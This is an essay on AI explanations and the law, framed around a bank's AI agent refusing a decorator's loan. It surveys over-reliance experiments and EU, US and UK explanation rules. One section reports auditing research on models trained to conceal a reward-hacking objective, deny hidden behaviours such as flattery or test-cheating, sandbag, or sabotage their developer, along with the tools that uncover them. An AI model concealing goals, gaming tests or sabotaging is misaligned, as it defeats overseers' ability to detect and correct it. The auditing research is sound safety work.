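On the puzzles, written reasons and probabilities led to similar overall accuracy, but people who saw the reasons corrected less than half as many AI errors. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, those who saw the reasons would have been more accurate overall, at 77.4% against 72.0%. A bank that measured only overall accuracy would then choose the written reasons, even though people corrected fewer errors with them. The puzzle results are only suggestive, because each group had 20 people, the difference in corrected errors narrowly missed statistical significance, and the reasons and the probabilities came from different AI models.

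A larger experiment found a similar problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it.

The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, although people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation. Much of this increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. If the increase had been the same for right and wrong predictions, accuracy should have improved, because GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. The researchers hadn't planned to compare right and wrong predictions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest. The extremely persuasive explanations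 didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, but they slowed people down.

This over-reliance may arise because people who can't judge an answer directly judge instead whether the reason given for it makes sense. A language model can write a sensible reason for a wrong answer, so a sensible reason is poor evidence that the answer is right. For example, "Her two biggest contracts end in April, so her income will probably fall" sounds just as sensible if the decorator has already signed two new ones.

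### Reasons that are cheap to check

Written reasons worked much better on the LSAT, raising people's accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. The people who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. They accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, though they still missed over half of its errors.

One plausible explanation is that LSAT reasons are easier to check. A reader can compare each step of the argument with the passage, whereas a sentence about shapes is hard to match to a grid of them. But the experiments didn't test this, and a different AI model wrote the reasons for each task.

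Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either alone, because the explanations rarely help the person verify the AI's answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) builds on this by proposing to measure whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. This differs from testing whether they can predict the system. The loan officer might know that the agent will refuse anyone whose contracts end soon, but not whether it should have refused the decorator.

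*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares ways of helping people check AI-generated answers. Explanations from a language model that also recommended a verdict led people to miss errors, but a tool that only helped them find the relevant information did not. People didn't say they trusted the explanations more than the other kinds of help, but when given the explanations, they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more. When the answers were lists or summaries, people were somewhat less accurate with either tool than with the plain document.

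At the bank, this is like the difference between giving the officer a link to the page with the contract's end date and giving her a paragraph that concludes the refusal is sound. With the link, she can easily check whether the contract ends in April and ask the decorator about new work. The link doesn't show whether the end date is why the agent refused the decorator. An explanation can therefore help the officer reach a better decision even if it isn't faithful.

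Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write explanations that help people make correct judgements. Participants read a short text and judged whether a person or an AI had written it, using hints such as "look for informal emotive language". The researchers used about 21,000 of these judgements to build a simulator of how people respond to hints. They then rewarded the model for hints that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer.

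The researchers tested the result on 1,277 people. Those who saw no hints were right 50.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Hints from the untrained model raised this to 51.2%, and hints from the newly trained model raised it to 63.8%. The researchers also trained models to write hints that people preferred, or to get the answers right themselves. With hints from these models, people were right at most 55.2% of the time, which is further evidence that people don't necessarily decide better with explanations they like.

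The successful hints may have worked partly by giving away the answer. When an AI had written the text, 81.4% of them pointed to features that people associate with AI writing, compared with under 40% for each of the other kinds of hint. Nothing in the training rewarded the model for reporting how it had reached its own view. The method also requires the right answers during training, and a bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the bank used its agent's past decisions as the right answers instead, it would be training the agent to persuade loan officers to agree with it.

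### Specialists looking for a hidden objective

The people in these experiments were mostly members of the public who saw one explanation at a time. Auditors can investigate for longer and use better tools. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well such investigations work by training a language model to have a particular objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the designers intended. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

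One technique from that work had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret when answering as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. In a separate exercise by Taylor and colleagues that year, access to a model's inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

It is hard to tell from such exercises which tool helped most, because a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore started using AI agents as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), one agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

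In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

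The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

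Most of the success therefore came from observing how the models behaved in varied situations, not from explanations of their internals. But internal evidence sometimes helped the agent work out what to look for. One model was biased against regulating AI, and the agent found this bias in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. A sparse autoencoder revealed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and it found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts. But some tools that didn't need activations worked even better on this model.

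The agent often had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. To succeed, it needed to turn a list of concepts into a claim about what the model does and when, then test that claim. None of the tools did this for the agent, although it is much of the work of producing a semantic explanation.

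*AuditBench* doesn't penalise wrong guesses, whereas a real auditor who made nine false accusations for every true one would soon lose credibility. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did test for false alarms. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit would catch a model that hid its sabotage.

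### Explaining a decision someone else made

At many banks, the employee who talks to a loan applicant can't overturn the AI system's decision. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who use AI systems at work, including five bankers and loan officers, for *From Tool to Agent*. The banks' systems approved or refused loans, and the staff had to explain the results to customers, a role Lee and colleagues call "explainer-of-record". They call the wider problem of workers having to answer for decisions they no longer make "accountability-authority asymmetry".

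One loan officer described a customer who had referred a friend in a very similar situation. The system approved one and refused the other. This raises the contrastive question that the decorator might ask about her brother, but the officer had no answer and could only apologise. Another banker wanted to know what a refused customer could change to get the loan approved. Branch managers also described bankruptcies that had followed medical bills or natural disasters. They thought these cases deserved different treatment, but the system gave them little opportunity to add the context.

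The doctors in the study still made the final decision, and they wanted different things from an explanation. A radiologist wanted to know when the system might be unreliable, for example because a scan differed from those it was trained on. Experienced doctors wanted brief signals they could compare with their own judgement, while trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from.

A bank employee who only passes on an explanation can't easily tell if it is a rationalisation, because she can't rerun the application and may not have seen the file. If the system's stated reason is wrong, she will repeat it in good faith, and the decorator may spend a year acting on it. These interviews are good evidence of what workers feel they lack, but they can't show that better explanations would improve outcomes for customers.

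### What people do with an explanation

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026), nine doctors and five teachers looked at a mock-up of an AI system that recommended either drug doses or computer science classes. They described what they would want to know and what they would do with that information. The paper catalogues 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action from their answers.

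Most of the actions that Mansi and colleagues counted were changes in what someone thought, such as recognising another option or deciding how far to trust the system. There were 2,190 of these, compared with 200 uses of the system itself and 270 actions outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. An evaluation that recorded only clicks and overturned decisions would miss most of these actions.

People most often mentioned references to outside sources they trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards, which they could use to check the recommendation. They also wanted to know what would happen if they reported a mistake. One teacher said they would lose faith in the system if a correction took a semester, because they had to place their students now.

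The participants were shown a picture of a system and described what they would do, so the counts don't show what doctors and teachers do at work. An explanation can also change someone's mind for the worse. One doctor said that seeing which variables the model used would make them trust it more, and the catalogue lists this as an action. More trust would help the patient only if the recommended dose was right.

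## What explanations does the law require?

In many countries, the law would require the bank to explain its refusals to the decorator, but what it would have to tell her depends on where she lives. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by automated means alone. That phrase could cover anything from a formula to a sentence of reassurance. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified it in February 2025, in a dispute about a phone contract.

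### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The agency went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more than it already had.

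CK had only a score and a statement that the agency had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic facts about her. This is a quantitative explanation of sorts, but it doesn't reveal which of those facts counted against her. More seriously, the score showed very good credit standing, although the phone company had refused her for having poor credit. An Austrian court later saw clear signs that the agency's information was contrary to the facts.

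In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so, saying the agency had already done enough, even though the agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling. She sued again, and this time the court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert added a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

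### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of the result it produced. The GDPR lets people give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, and the court reasoned that they can't do either effectively if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. The company therefore has to give a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

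The Court ruled that a company can't comply just by sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list would have let a statistician recalculate CK's score, but the formula on it would not have been an explanation by itself. Drawing on earlier EU guidelines, the Court said that companies should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm.

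They also can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. This rule is demanding because, as the European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page introducing the EU's law on AI, says, it is often not possible to find out why an AI system made a decision. A bank that can't find out why its agent refuses people could struggle to use the agent lawfully for these decisions.

An adequate explanation has to let the person understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The Court also suggested that the Austrian judges could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the decorator that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

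The agency also had to explain why CK's two results conflicted. If the profile that led to the refusal differed from the one she had received, she could demand the one actually used under her ordinary right to see her data.

The CJEU held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

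### How far is this a right to a semantic explanation?

The ruling matches two of the four tests for a semantic explanation quite well. The explanation has to use concepts the listener has, which is why a formula isn't enough. It also has to be faithful, because of the words "actually applied". If the decorator's bank blamed her debts for a refusal caused by her contracts, its letter would breach this standard even if her debts would have justified refusing her.

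It falls short on the other two tests. A company may give either the rationale or the criteria, so a list such as "income, missed payments, contract end dates" might be enough. That list doesn't show whether the system treated the end dates as a sign that her income would fall or that her paperwork was incomplete, and the company doesn't have to state the system's objective. The person also doesn't get to choose the contrastive question. The decorator might learn what income would have got her the loan, but not why the bank approved her two years ago.

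CK can verify that the agency holds correct facts about her. The expert thought she would need other people's scores to check the agency's account, but the Court didn't give her an automatic right to them. A regulator or judge may have to check the account for her.

Counterfactual explanations can satisfy a court and still mislead the person who receives them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. Her bank tells her she needs $14,000 in the account to get a loan. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save all of it, and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that $14,000 will still be enough when she is two years older and earning more, and that having more than $14,000 wouldn't hurt. With a complicated model, any of these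 assumptions could be false. The bank's statement would still be correct, because it described only one case close to hers in which the model approves the loan.

Günther and colleagues propose that companies attach an "explanation card" listing the conditions under which the advice holds. Their example uses a simple model trained on German credit data, and the advice is that an applicant increase her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this will work as long as she doesn't open a current account. Her housing makes no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the result. The card is much more useful than the number alone, but it takes more work, because the bank has to examine how its model behaves near both the applicant's current situation and the suggested change. For some models, the bank would have to state on the card that the advice is fragile.

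### Would a justification be better?

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that technical explanations of credit scores often give people nothing they can use. One of his examples is a statement that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal. Another is the counterfactual that the bank would have approved the application had the applicant been 50 or younger. Applicants can't change their age, though the counterfactual would be very useful in a discrimination claim. Górski wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification of the decision as well as a technical account.

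He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. Judges might reach a verdict partly by instinct, but we assess the reasons they publish. Similarly, on this view, a borrower's concern is whether the lender can defend the refusal by legal and social standards.

The proposal would be useful in lending because the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. A justification would show whether the lender thinks it met that standard, which no attribution can do. But a justification can't replace a faithful explanation. The letter about the decorator's debts was a good justification, but a dropped digit had caused the refusal, and she wasted a year because of the letter. Górski asks for both, and the words "actually applied" mean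 that an EU lender couldn't offer the justification alone under the GDPR.

### Four audiences in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. In the Act, the "provider" is the developer and the "deployer" is the operator. Several of its articles concern explanation, each for a different audience.

| Article | Whom it mainly serves | What they should get |
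|---|---|---|
| 12 | People who monitor or investigate the system | An automatic log of events while the system runs |
| 13 | The operator | Instructions, and enough information to interpret the system's output |
| 14 | The people assigned to oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| 86 | The affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

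Article 12 requires a record of events that help people trace problems, and doesn't mention the system's reasons. A log that shows only when the bank's agent opened the decorator's file and when it sent the refusal might well comply. An investigator would want much more, as the reconstruction of Anthropic's incidents showed.

Article 13 comes closer to requiring explanation, but for the bank rather than its customers. The developer's instructions have to cover any features the system has for explaining its output "where applicable", so a system with no such features can still comply. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A bank that gives its loan officer persuasive paragraphs could make that tendency worse, since fluent reasons made people accept more wrong answers in the experiments. Górski sets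 both articles aside partly because they govern what passes between developers and operators and give borrowers nothing directly.

Article 86 is the one the decorator could use herself. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the operator if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers some decisions that the GDPR right may miss, because that right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 applies whenever the operator bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. Article 86 could therefore still apply if the loan officer considers the agent's recommendation before signing the refusal.

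Article 86 requires less than the GDPR right. The bank must explain what part the system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It might be enough to say, "Our system recommended refusal, a loan officer agreed, and the main elements were your missed payments and the end dates of your contracts." BEUC, the European consumer organisation that lobbied for Article 86, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article doesn't include that test, so a court would have to read it in, as the CJEU did with the GDPR.

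Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that it will remain secondary to the GDPR. For consumer loans, Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it completely. That directive entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision, but it protects only people borrowing for private purposes. The decorator wants a van for her business, so she would probably fall outside the directive and might need Article 86.

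### When do these duties apply?

The duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026, partly because technical standards weren't ready, the EU amended the Act and postponed both. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

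- 2 August 2026: most of the Act applies.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply.

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Articles 12, 13 and 14 to December 2027 for credit scoring, but not Article 86. It postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the high-risk classification and the duties of developers and operators, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The official consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 86*, marks no change to the article. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, likewise explains that provisions the amendment doesn't mention keep their original dates.

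People have formally had this right since August 2026, but it is less clear whether anyone can use it yet. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems listed in an annex to the Act, and credit scoring is on that list. But the rule that makes the listed systems high-risk is in the part of the Act that the EU postponed. The amendment doesn't settle whether being on the list is enough, so a borrower could argue that it is, and a bank could reply that no credit system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

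A second clause could matter for longer. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the decorator's bank were in the EU, had introduced its system in October 2027 and had never significantly redesigned it, a literal reading of the clause would leave her without an Article 86 right in 2029. Her GDPR right wouldn't depend on any of these dates.

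The amendment also created a duty to explain AI systems to a regulator. The EU's AI Office can now order the companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. Its inspectors can question staff on site, and it can bring in independent experts. A company that responds to the Office's requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. The Office is therefore much better able than the decorator to find out whether an explanation is faithful. Its powers mainly cover AI systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National financial supervisors generally still oversee credit systems that banks provide.

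### Principal reasons in the United States

US federal law gives no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but it has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The Act covers both business and consumer credit, so it would cover a loan for the decorator's van.

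Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. Official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, a faithfulness requirement that predates modern explainable AI by decades. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

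A lender only has to name the factor that counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, it doesn't have to describe how or why the factor did so, and may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. A notice to the decorator could therefore read only "contract end dates", which is roughly a feature attribution without the numbers.

Like the attribution, it also depends on what the lender compares her with. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way of picking the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Suppose a lender awards points for income and payment record and requires 60 to pass.

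| | Income | Payment record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decorator | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Average applicant | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Average applicant who just passed | 22 | 38 | 60 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points short on income and 5 on her payment record, so her income is the main reason. Compared with people who just passed, she is 2 points short on income and 13 on her payment record, so her payment record is the main reason. Both reasons are accurate and the lender can send either, but she would respond to each differently. The second comparison seems more useful to someone who wants to pass next time.

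Lenders have the same duty when they use complicated models. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the position that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying its algorithm is too opaque, and can't tick the nearest item on a sample form if the real reason is something else. A regulator can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself, and only Congress can repeal it.

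### Six types of explanation in the United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The most detailed official advice on what to tell people is non-binding guidance published in 2020 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. Parliament has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

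The part of the guidance that matters most here, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, describes six types:

- A rationale explanation gives the reasons for the decision in plain language.
- A responsibility explanation identifies who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- A data explanation covers what data the organisation used and how.
- A fairness explanation describes the steps it took against bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
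- A safety and performance explanation describes what it did to make the system accurate, secure and reliable.
- An impact explanation describes how it considered and monitored the system's effects on people and society.

The decorator might not need all six, but the first three would be useful to her. If the form reader had dropped a digit from her income, a rationale explanation would only give low income as the reason. She would see the mistake if a data explanation showed her the figure, and a responsibility explanation would identify whom to contact about it.

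The ICO divides each type of explanation into process-based and outcome-based versions. An outcome-based explanation concerns one decision. When it covers the rationale, it should identify which variables mattered, describe them in everyday language, and clarify how a statistical result applies to the person concerned. The last step is unusual, and it is valuable because it addresses the gap between knowing that people with similar figures have often defaulted and having a reason to think that the decorator will.

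A process-based explanation is meant to show that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. It only partly overlaps with a training-history explanation, because the bank could truthfully describe a careful procedure for choosing its training data without knowing that one lender had miscoded its records. The guidance includes a question about how the organisation vetted data from third parties. That is the right question in this case, and a bank with no good answer would know to check that data.

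The ICO's guidance states that the main aim of an explanation is "justifying a particular result to the individual", but the ICO also wants explanations to help people decide whether the reasoning was flawed. These aims can conflict, because an organisation that sets out to justify its decisions will look for reasons that sound good, and these may not be the ones that led to the decision. The guidance would be safer if it put finding the actual reasons first.

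### Reasons, factors, mechanisms and records

These rules ask for different things, so one document is unlikely to satisfy them all.

| Rule | What it mainly asks for | What it doesn't clearly require |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | Reasons or criteria, in terms the person understands | What the system inferred or was aiming at |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Records of events | The reasons behind them |
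| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Enough about the system's working to interpret and control it | Anything for the affected person |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | How the system reached its output |
| US credit law | Specific factors | How or why each factor counted |
| UK guidance | Reasons, with evidence of good practice | Compliance, since it isn't binding |

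Suppose the bank's letter to the decorator gave only "contract end dates" as its reason. If that was the true principal reason, the letter could satisfy the American requirement for specific reasons. It would be a weak answer under the GDPR, because she couldn't tell how the bank had used the dates. Adding one sentence, "We took these as a sign that your income would fall", would help a good deal, provided the bank had established that this was true.

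None of the rules gives her a right to a trace of the model's computation, and a full trace would fail under the GDPR for the same reason as a formula. A regulator might still want a trace to check the bank's letter. CK could see that something was wrong because her good score contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a bad score and a plausible but false reason for it, she could not have known the reason was false.

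## What explanations can operators, auditors and overseers reasonably demand?

The law sets only a minimum, so banks, auditors and regulators still have to decide how much explanation to insist on. They could use the explanations they already accept from loan officers as a benchmark.

### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. It also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems, even if they were somewhat less accurate.

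Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that nobody holds people to this standard. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, although that view may rest on little more than an impression. An applicant's clothes can sway a human lender within seconds. We accept a few sentences of reasons from all these people, and Zerilli and colleagues think we should accept the same kind of explanation from machines.

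They would set the standard by the stakes, not by who is deciding. Parole decisions would need regular independent checks of performance, whether a person or a program makes them, while a certificate of fitness might be enough for a film recommender. One objection is that a single algorithm can rule on millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that a wider impact raises the stakes for any decision-maker. Under this standard, a bank should still check an agent that handles every application more closely than an officer who handles fifty a week, because the agent's decisions affect more people.

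They make a good case for asking machines for reasons, but their examples of suitable explanations are less convincing. One, from an imaginary car insurer, puts plus or minus signs beside facts such as the driver's age and the number of trips at night. This is a feature attribution with the numbers removed. It doesn't give the system's reasons, such as what it inferred from night driving.

### What is different about machines

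*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) uses the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX that killed 189 people to defend a double standard. A faulty sensor sent the wrong reading to software that automatically adjusted the aircraft's angle. A semantic explanation is easy to give: the system took the nose to be too high, so it pushed the nose down. This is true, but it leaves out that the designers had let the system depend heavily on one sensor, which anyone trying to prevent the next crash needed to know.

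Facts about design can help explain human behavior too. If someone swears uncontrollably because of a neurological disorder, the disorder explains it better than any intention would. But we can inspect and redesign software much more easily than a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this makes us more responsible for how software turns out. They regard the higher standard for software as a default that a large enough benefit could override. They also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. For example, a bank can read every line its AI agent writes, but reading an employee's private notes would be intrusive.

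They also argue that some systems may have no reasons we can state. An image classifier's decision might depend on one pixel's value raised to the seventh power, multiplied by the cube root of another's, which corresponds to no everyday belief. Researchers have since learned to label many internal patterns, so fewer systems may be this opaque than it seemed in 2021. But where no label fits, anyone who demands a reason in plain words will get an invented one.

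Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI systems may be as transparent as people but argues that their hidden parts are more dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so we have long experience of how they go wrong. We know roughly how a prejudiced loan officer will behave, but a model might discriminate in a way nobody has thought to look for. The argument has less force for a small scoring model that a bank has run unchanged for ten years, since its behavior is fairly predictable. An agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months is less predictable, so Hill's argument supports checking its explanations again after each replacement.

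People also treat stated reasons as commitments. If a loan officer says she refused a decorator because the decorator's contracts end soon, her colleagues will expect her to treat the next such applicant the same way. A reason can shape later choices even if it was false at first. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, participants who had defended the face they originally turned down tended to choose it when asked again. A separate program that explains a model's outputs has no such influence on the model. An agent's written reasons can affect the rest of a run, but the next application normally starts a new run that doesn't include them.

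This means that a person's reason carries some information about future decisions that a machine's may lack. It doesn't make the officer's original explanation true, though, and the decorator wants to know about a past refusal. The bank can make up for the missing information by enforcing consistency itself. If the agent gives a contract ending within six months as its reason, the bank can search for approved applicants with equally short contracts. If it finds many, the stated reason is false or at least incomplete.

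These differences justify asking for things that people can't provide, such as design records, full logs and replays. They don't give us grounds to expect more accurate reasons from machines than from people.

### Can a simple or well-tested model avoid the problem?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) prefers models that people can read directly. A simpler model used to explain a complicated one can't agree with it in every case, or we could use the simpler one instead. If the two agree on 90% of cases, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and the people receiving them can't tell which.

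Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts just as accurately. Judges could also see that this simpler model ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, and many judges may not realise this.

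Rudin argues that interpretable models don't generally have to be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results made a bigger difference, because they helped the team find faults in the data. A readable model might have helped the decorator's bank in the same way, if somebody had noticed the model's huge penalty for missed payments and checked the lender's records.

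*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use a black box without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all black boxes, since it is very hard to prove that no such model exists. It would be more practical to require a bank to make a serious attempt at building a simple model and show its regulator how much accuracy it would lose by using it. That seems reasonable for a scoring model that uses income, debts and missed payments.

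It is harder to apply to an agent that reads contracts, but the bank could split the job. A language model would find the end dates, which anyone can check against the documents, and a short list of rules would make the decision. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a similar division for robots in places like nuclear waste stores. Neural networks would do narrow jobs such as recognising objects, while a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans would make the main decisions. Since those beliefs and goals would drive the decisions, the robot could report them as its actual reasons. The paper presents only a design, and splitting the job has a drawback. A letter from a promising new client would not affect the bank's decision unless somebody had written a rule about such letters.

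A simple type of model can also become unreadable if it doesn't suit the problem. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a decision tree, which compares one fact at a time with a fixed number. If people default when their debts exceed their income, the tree needs a long series of rules to approximate that single comparison.

Another view is that tested reliability can replace explanation. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this reliabilism and discusses it as a rival to explainable AI in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons, by contrast, long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Other evidence may also answer a question more directly than an explanation would. Someone worried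 about discrimination, for example, might learn more by comparing refusal rates among similar applicants than by reading the reasons for each refusal.

These examples show that decisions still need testing even when they come with a good explanation. They are weaker evidence that testing is enough on its own, particularly in lending. Doctors can see whether patients who take aspirin feel better, but a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Good average results also don't help the decorator show that her case was an exception.

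Tests are also poor at ruling out rare failures. Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without sending anyone's data to the wrong place. Even if the tests perfectly resembled real work, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level (roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs). At that rate, it would fail about 100 times in 10,000 applications.

### How to write a requirement

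The requirement "the system must be explainable" is of little use because nobody could tell whether a developer had met it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines several earlier definitions of an explanation into one that is more useful for writing requirements. Under this definition, an explanation is a piece of information I that helps a representative R of some group understand a matter X, in a context C, with a goal θ.

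Each symbol is a blank to fill in. At the bank, X might be the agent's refusal of an application, R a loan officer who can't see inside the model, C the ten minutes before the refusal letter goes out, and θ deciding whether to overturn the refusal. If the bank leaves θ blank, the developer may choose an easier goal, such as making applicants feel satisfied. Leue and colleagues also argue that the definition should include correctness.

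Sheh and Monteath propose specifying the kind of explanation needed along three dimensions, which they call source, depth and scope.

| Dimension | Possible requirements | Example for the decorator |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The explanation comes from the process that made the decision | The rules that the program applied to her |
| | Someone fits it to the decision afterwards | A simpler model that usually gives the same answers |
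| Depth | Which inputs the system used | "Contract end dates" |
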